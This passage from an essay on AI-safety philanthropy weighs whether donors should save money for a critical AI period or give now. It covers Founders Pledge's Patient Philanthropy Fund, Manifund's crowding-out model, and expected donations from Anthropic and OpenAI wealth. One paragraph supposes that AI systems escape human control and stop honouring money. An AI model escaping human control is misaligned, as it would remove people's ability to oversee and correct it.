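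She could fix the purpose and the deadline but leave the method open. The foundation's constitution might require the board to spend all the money on preventing catastrophe from AI by a certain date, unless an outside panel agrees to an extension. A donor with $100,000 hardly needs a foundation for this. She could write the same terms in a letter and ask a friend to hold her to them. The letter would have no legal force, but it would leave her free to respond to new evidence.

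### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge has run a governed reserve, the Patient Philanthropy Fund, since November 2021. It invests donations in a global stock index fund and is meant to make large grants only when an extraordinary need or opportunity arises, which could be years or centuries away. The Patient Philanthropy Fund is a special trust within the charity's UK branch. Donors give up control to a committee of five, including Trammell, whose research on the timing of giving helped inspire the fund.

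The committee also makes one small grant a year, worth less than 1% of the fund, to build a track record and keep its procedures working. According to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the latest was $5,393 to METR in September 2025 for its work on AI capabilities and time horizons. METR was a good choice because its work could help the fund recognise an extraordinary moment.

The METR grant was a tiny rehearsal, though, since the fund holds about $3.25 million, roughly 600 times as much. Its four listed grants since 2022 total about $12,000. They have given the committee practice in agreeing on a recipient, but not in finding 20 good projects within a month or checking what a team could do with $1 million. All five members also have other jobs, according to the fund's website. A better rehearsal would be to give away $300,000 in two weeks and study what went wrong, even though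 that would use nearly a tenth of the fund.

The fund has grown more slowly than its founders hoped. In *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024), Founders Pledge expected it to reach $10 million within a couple of years. At that size it plans to add other kinds of investment, and when it launched the fund it said $10 million was roughly where private equity became practical. Adding private equity may be wise for a fund with a horizon of centuries, but it would make a crunch-time reserve harder to spend quickly, because stakes in private companies can take months to sell and an index fund takes a day.

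The fund is due to become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then. The ten years end in late 2031, and under many of the forecasts above, the window will have closed by then. Founders Pledge acknowledged in the 2024 review that experts now expected advanced AI sooner. It advised donors who see AI as more urgent to split their money between the Patient Philanthropy Fund and its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which makes grants continuously.

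Pairing the patient fund with an active one is the part of the design most worth copying, because a reserve attached to an active grantmaker wouldn't have to find its grantees from scratch. Founders Pledge's *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together* explains that in a crisis such as a severe pandemic, the patient fund could use what the active fund had learned to direct its money to the most important groups.

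Founders Pledge reacted quickly to two shocks in 2025 without using its Patient Philanthropy Fund. Its *Funding high-impact global change* (2026) records that it launched a Rapid Response Fund in February, the month the US suspended foreign aid. In March, after the climate organisation Breakthrough Energy suddenly closed, it made a $3.5 million grant from its Climate Fund. Neither emergency clearly belonged to a fund meant for the long-term future. But the March grant alone was larger than the whole patient fund, and it came from a fund whose staff were already making climate grants.

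## Would a reserve still matter once other money and AI wealth arrive?

Even if a donor can move her money in time, other people may have already funded the work she had in mind. Manifund makes this objection to MacAskill's plan. Many people who expect an intelligence explosion and intend to donate already own shares in AI companies. If her investments do very well, theirs will too, and they will be donating alongside her once they can sell.

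Manifund gives the example of a donor with $1 billion. This year, that could be half of philanthropic funding, which implies a total of $2 billion. If she waits, her money might grow to $10 billion. But other donors have $100 billion a year "waiting to come online", all of it in AI stocks, so that money would also have grown tenfold. Her $10 billion would then be 1% of $1 trillion a year. If impact is proportional to a donor's share of spending, waiting would reduce her impact by a factor of 50.

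In the break-even condition, G is 10. The total is 500 times as large, so each dollar buys 1/500 of the share it buys now. That makes m 0.002 and G × m 0.02. Her money's tenfold growth doesn't increase her share of the total, because the other donors' money grows tenfold too. The loss comes entirely from the new donors, who would give 50 times this year's total even if nobody's shares rose in value. If no new donors came and everyone's money grew tenfold, she would keep her half of the total and G × m would be 1.

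The trillion is an extreme figure. Americans gave $617 billion to charities of every kind in 2025, according to a count that Canelakes (2026) cites in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The argument also holds for much smaller sums.

### When impact doesn't follow a donor's share

Manifund's assumption, which it calls a simple model, gives the same result as Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule. Returns diminish more slowly with the exponent of 0.3 that Cook and Corlouer used for research. With that exponent, a 500-fold increase in spending would make an extra dollar worth about 1/77 as much. G × m would then be 0.13, so waiting would still be much worse than giving now.

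The model also leaves out any change in what money can do. A fuller version is

m = b × (total spending now ÷ total spending in the window)

where b is how much more good it would do to raise total spending by 1% in the window than to raise it by 1% now. Manifund's illustration sets b at 1. If AI labour lets donors buy research that nobody could buy before, b could be much higher. Suppose funders can find $2 billion of excellent projects today and already pay for all of them. If AI systems could usefully absorb $50 billion in the window and donors offered only $20 billion, money would be scarcer than it is now, even though there was ten times as much of it.

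A donor's share of the whole field's funding is also a poor measure of how much her money matters if other donors avoid the work she cares about. Someone who gives $100,000 a year to a subject that otherwise receives $300,000 provides a quarter of its funding, however many billions go elsewhere. But a large share of a subject's funding doesn't guarantee impact, since someone who gives $1 to a subject with no other donors provides all of its funding and achieves nothing. And if she pays for something that a large funder was about to support, her real contribution is whatever that funder does with the money it saves.

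### How much money is coming, and when?

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. That would be about a sixfold increase in two years, before most of the new AI wealth becomes available. Under Manifund's model, if Coefficient Giving were the only funder, this growth would make a donated dollar worth about a sixth as much.

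Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that new AI wealth could bring a much larger sum, roughly $40 billion a year. That assumes Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares and the new donors spend 10% of their assets annually. The money would go to every cause, from malaria to farm animals, and Berger said it would be less than a tenth of US philanthropy. The estimate comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who counted about $370 billion in assets. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* notes that her annual figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster.

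Anthropic's November listing met half of the first condition. It raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI hasn't listed. It confirmed a confidential filing in June (Barmann, *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*, 2026), and in November its president said it expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

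The assets total close to $430 billion, at least as much as Ransohoff assumed. Canelakes puts Anthropic's charitable fund, its employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts at about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November. The seven cofounders' promise to give away 80% of their shares would add about $118 billion at that price, though Anthropic describes these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

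The foundation gave only about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of those assets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing, adds that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and has paid out several hundred million. The full $1 billion is only 0.6% of its assets.

History also suggests that donors will give more slowly than 10% a year. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who debated Berger at an Asterisk event in July, said that wealthy people have tended to give only 1 to 1.5% annually. He expected many new donors to leave their money in donor-advised funds, which have no minimum payout. Berger was less worried because he believed such funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich replied that the average can be that high even if some people leave an account untouched for a lifetime.

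The table shows how much this rate matters. It assumes the field spends $2 billion a year now, the new donors have $400 billion, and a quarter of their giving goes to AI safety (an invented share that is probably high). The last column gives the break-even b for a donor whose reserve triples, with q = 0.4 and f = 0.5.

| New donors give each year | Field's yearly spending | Value of a dollar if b = 1 | b needed to break even |
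|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2 billion | 1 | 1.7 |
| 1.25% | $3.25 billion | 0.62 | 2.7 |
| 5% | $7 billion | 0.29 | 5.8 |
| 10% | $12 billion | 0.17 | 10 |

These figures overstate the value of the reserve because they are based on the donor's money tripling while everyone else's stays the same. If the new donors also triple their wealth and give 10% of it, the field spends $32 billion a year, and MacAskill's bargains would have to be good enough to give her a b of about 27.

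The timing of the new money matters as much as the amount. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading. Lock-ups on most of the rest last until as late as mid-May 2027, and the cofounders may have to keep some of their shares until November 2027. OpenAI's employees will probably face a similar wait after their own listing. If the window opened in July 2026 and lasts 12 months, employees would have about two months to give before it closed, and most of the cofounders' money would arrive too late. A donor with cash would face little competition in that case, but she should already be spending it. Most of this wealth could be available by late 2028, so a reserve is most likely to compete with other money on the longer timelines that give it time to grow.

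### Which money could stay scarce?

AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) quotes Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches funders with scientific projects, as saying that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." Even if hundreds of billions arrive on time, new donors may spend them first on causes with established charities. AI resilience is one of the OpenAI Foundation's three initial programmes, and another is curing diseases. Other donors' money may also be unsuitable for some of the work that matters during the critical period.

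Independent investigation is the clearest example. METR takes no money from AI companies, so their extra billions can't fund its investigations. The OpenAI Foundation is a separate organisation, but it controls OpenAI and holds nearly all its wealth in the company. A rule that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the foundation about $1.7 billion, more than all the grants it approved in the past eight months. The foundation might still fund a critic, but a watchdog that accepted its money would have trouble persuading the public that it was free to criticise.

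Companies can also give in ways that leave recipients little choice about how to use the gift. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion for cyberdefence in the form of AI tools, training and technical help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). This may be as good as cash for a hospital that needs to fix its software, but an investigator who wants to test OpenAI's claims with another company's model can't use it.

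Some funders are more independent of AI companies than others. Coefficient Giving's money comes mostly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. AsiaOne reports that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting from it personally. A small donor who keeps her reserve in Anthropic shares has a weaker version of the same conflict of interest, and she would do better to hold something else if she wants to fund the company's critics.

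It is harder to tell whether political money will stay scarce. Few large donors fund lobbying now, so campaigns for strict rules may stay short of money, but Anthropic already funds some of this work through Public First. Money will probably be scarce for campaigns that AI companies oppose, such as one to ban some types of training, and for groups that want to say truthfully that no AI company funds them.

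New projects are a third case where a reserve could still matter, because a large funder can more easily give $20 million to an organisation with a track record than $50,000 to two people with an idea. For the same reason, a reserve may stay useful if it can fund individuals and companies as well as charities, or if it can pay out within days.

Suppose the donor with $100,000 saves it for one of these purposes, which receives $20 million a year now and will receive $40 million in the window. On Manifund's model, a dollar in the window would be worth half as much as a dollar now, instead of a sixth, and with the table's other assumptions she would need a b of 3.3 instead of 10. A funder with $10 billion couldn't do the same, because its reserve would be 250 times everyone else's yearly spending on the purpose. Small reserves can therefore avoid crowding more easily, although MacAskill thinks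 the case for waiting is weaker for small donors.

A shortage of independent money later doesn't by itself justify waiting, because independent money is scarce today too. If a watchdog is as short of funds in 2026 as it will be in 2028, it might as well have the grant now and spend two years hiring. The donor needs a reason to expect a larger gap later, such as a likely rise in incidents to investigate or the possible loss of a major donor.

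A large increase in later funding can also make early grants more valuable, because large funders will at first choose mostly from existing organisations. Suppose, for illustration, that a $100,000 grant has a 5% chance of creating a group that later receives $20 million and uses it 20% better than the next-best recipient. The expected gain is worth $200,000 of the later funder's money, in addition to whatever the group does in the meantime. The case for starting the group now gets stronger as the amount the later funder has to give increases.

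### Outcomes in which money loses its use

A reserve could lose its value not only because of other donors but also because AI systems escape human control. Those systems would have no reason to honour a bank balance, so m would be zero for every dollar still unspent. f may already include this loss as money that didn't move in time. If so, the donor shouldn't count it again in m.

A government takeover would have a more mixed effect. If the US government merged the leading AI projects into one secret programme, it wouldn't need donations to pay for safety research, and it might not let outsiders near the best models. m could then fall close to zero for a reserve meant to buy frontier AI labour, though it would fall less for work on older models that anyone can download. m might rise for funding lawyers, journalists and policy experts who could question how officials were using the programme,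 since few other institutions could do so.

Seizure and market crashes mainly reduce G, but they also affect m because they hit other donors. In the last row of the table, if AI shares fall by 80%, the new donors' gifts to AI safety drop from $10 billion a year to $2 billion. The field's spending then drops from $12 billion to $4 billion, and a dollar becomes worth three times as much. A donor who held cash does three times as much good with it as she would have without the crash. One who held the same AI shares has a fifth of her money left, so even with the higher m she does 40% less good.

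This is a reason to keep some of a reserve outside AI investments. The Next Web warns that if AI shares fall, the budget for auditing AI will shrink just as the case for auditing grows stronger. That could happen if a dangerous incident caused the crash. If shares fell because AI had stopped improving, the critical period would probably be further away, and the donor wouldn't need her cash soon.

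Money could also lose its use because things go well. Reich told Asterisk's audience that if AGI brings abundance in 10 or 20 years, there may be fewer causes left that need philanthropy, which makes the case for spending now much stronger. OpenAI once warned its investors that it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. This affects a crunch-time reserve only if money is left over when the window closes. While the window is open, the same cheap AI labour that would later create abundance could raise m. The prospect of abundance is therefore a reason to finish spending before the window closes, but it doesn't help a donor decide whether to start this year or wait for the window.

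### Could capital matter more than before?

The blogger L Rudolf L argued the opposite in the 2024 essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Today, money often can't buy exceptional work, because talented people are hard to identify and many care about things other than pay. An AI system that can do the same work can be copied as often as someone will pay for it. Owners of capital could then buy results much more reliably, and people who have only their labour to offer would lose most of their bargaining power.

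In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that owners who no longer run or understand what they own tend to lose real control of it. The landed aristocracy held most of Britain's wealth before the Industrial Revolution, but that didn't let it keep control of the economy that followed.

Both could be right about different periods. During a 12-month window, courts and banks will probably still work, and a donor could hire AI researchers as L Rudolf L describes, which would push m above 1. Millidge's objection applies more to the years afterwards, and so to patient philanthropists and to donors who share MacAskill's interest in what kind of future follows if humanity survives. If capital keeps its power, such a donor might rationally save some money to influence later decisions about space or digital minds, though a donor who mainly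 fears extinction would gain little from doing so.

L Rudolf L's argument applies to everyone's capital, so it doesn't favor donors in particular. Anthropic's share sale raised eight times the total assets of a funder with $10 billion, and the company can spend the proceeds on chips. If money buys more research for all sides, a reserve improves the outcome only to the extent that its owner funds research the companies wouldn't.

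A donor can average m over the ways a window might go, assuming it has come and she has recognised it. Suppose, with invented numbers, there is a 20% chance that a government shuts outsiders out and m is 0.1, a 50% chance that a lot of new money enters the field and m is 0.5, and a 30% chance that AI labour is very productive while other money comes late, so that m is 4. The average is 1.47. If G is 3, q is 0.4 and f is 0.5, multiplying all four gives 0.88, which is a little worse than giving now. If m in the last case were 5, the result would be 1.06, a little better than giving now.

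More than four-fifths of that average comes from the last case. If the chance of that case is halved to 15% and the other 15 points are added to the chance of a flood, the product falls to 0.57. In 2027, the donor will get some evidence of how likely the last case is. Anthropic's employees will then be free to give, and she can see how much of their money reaches working charities, how quickly, and whether any goes to people who criticise the company.
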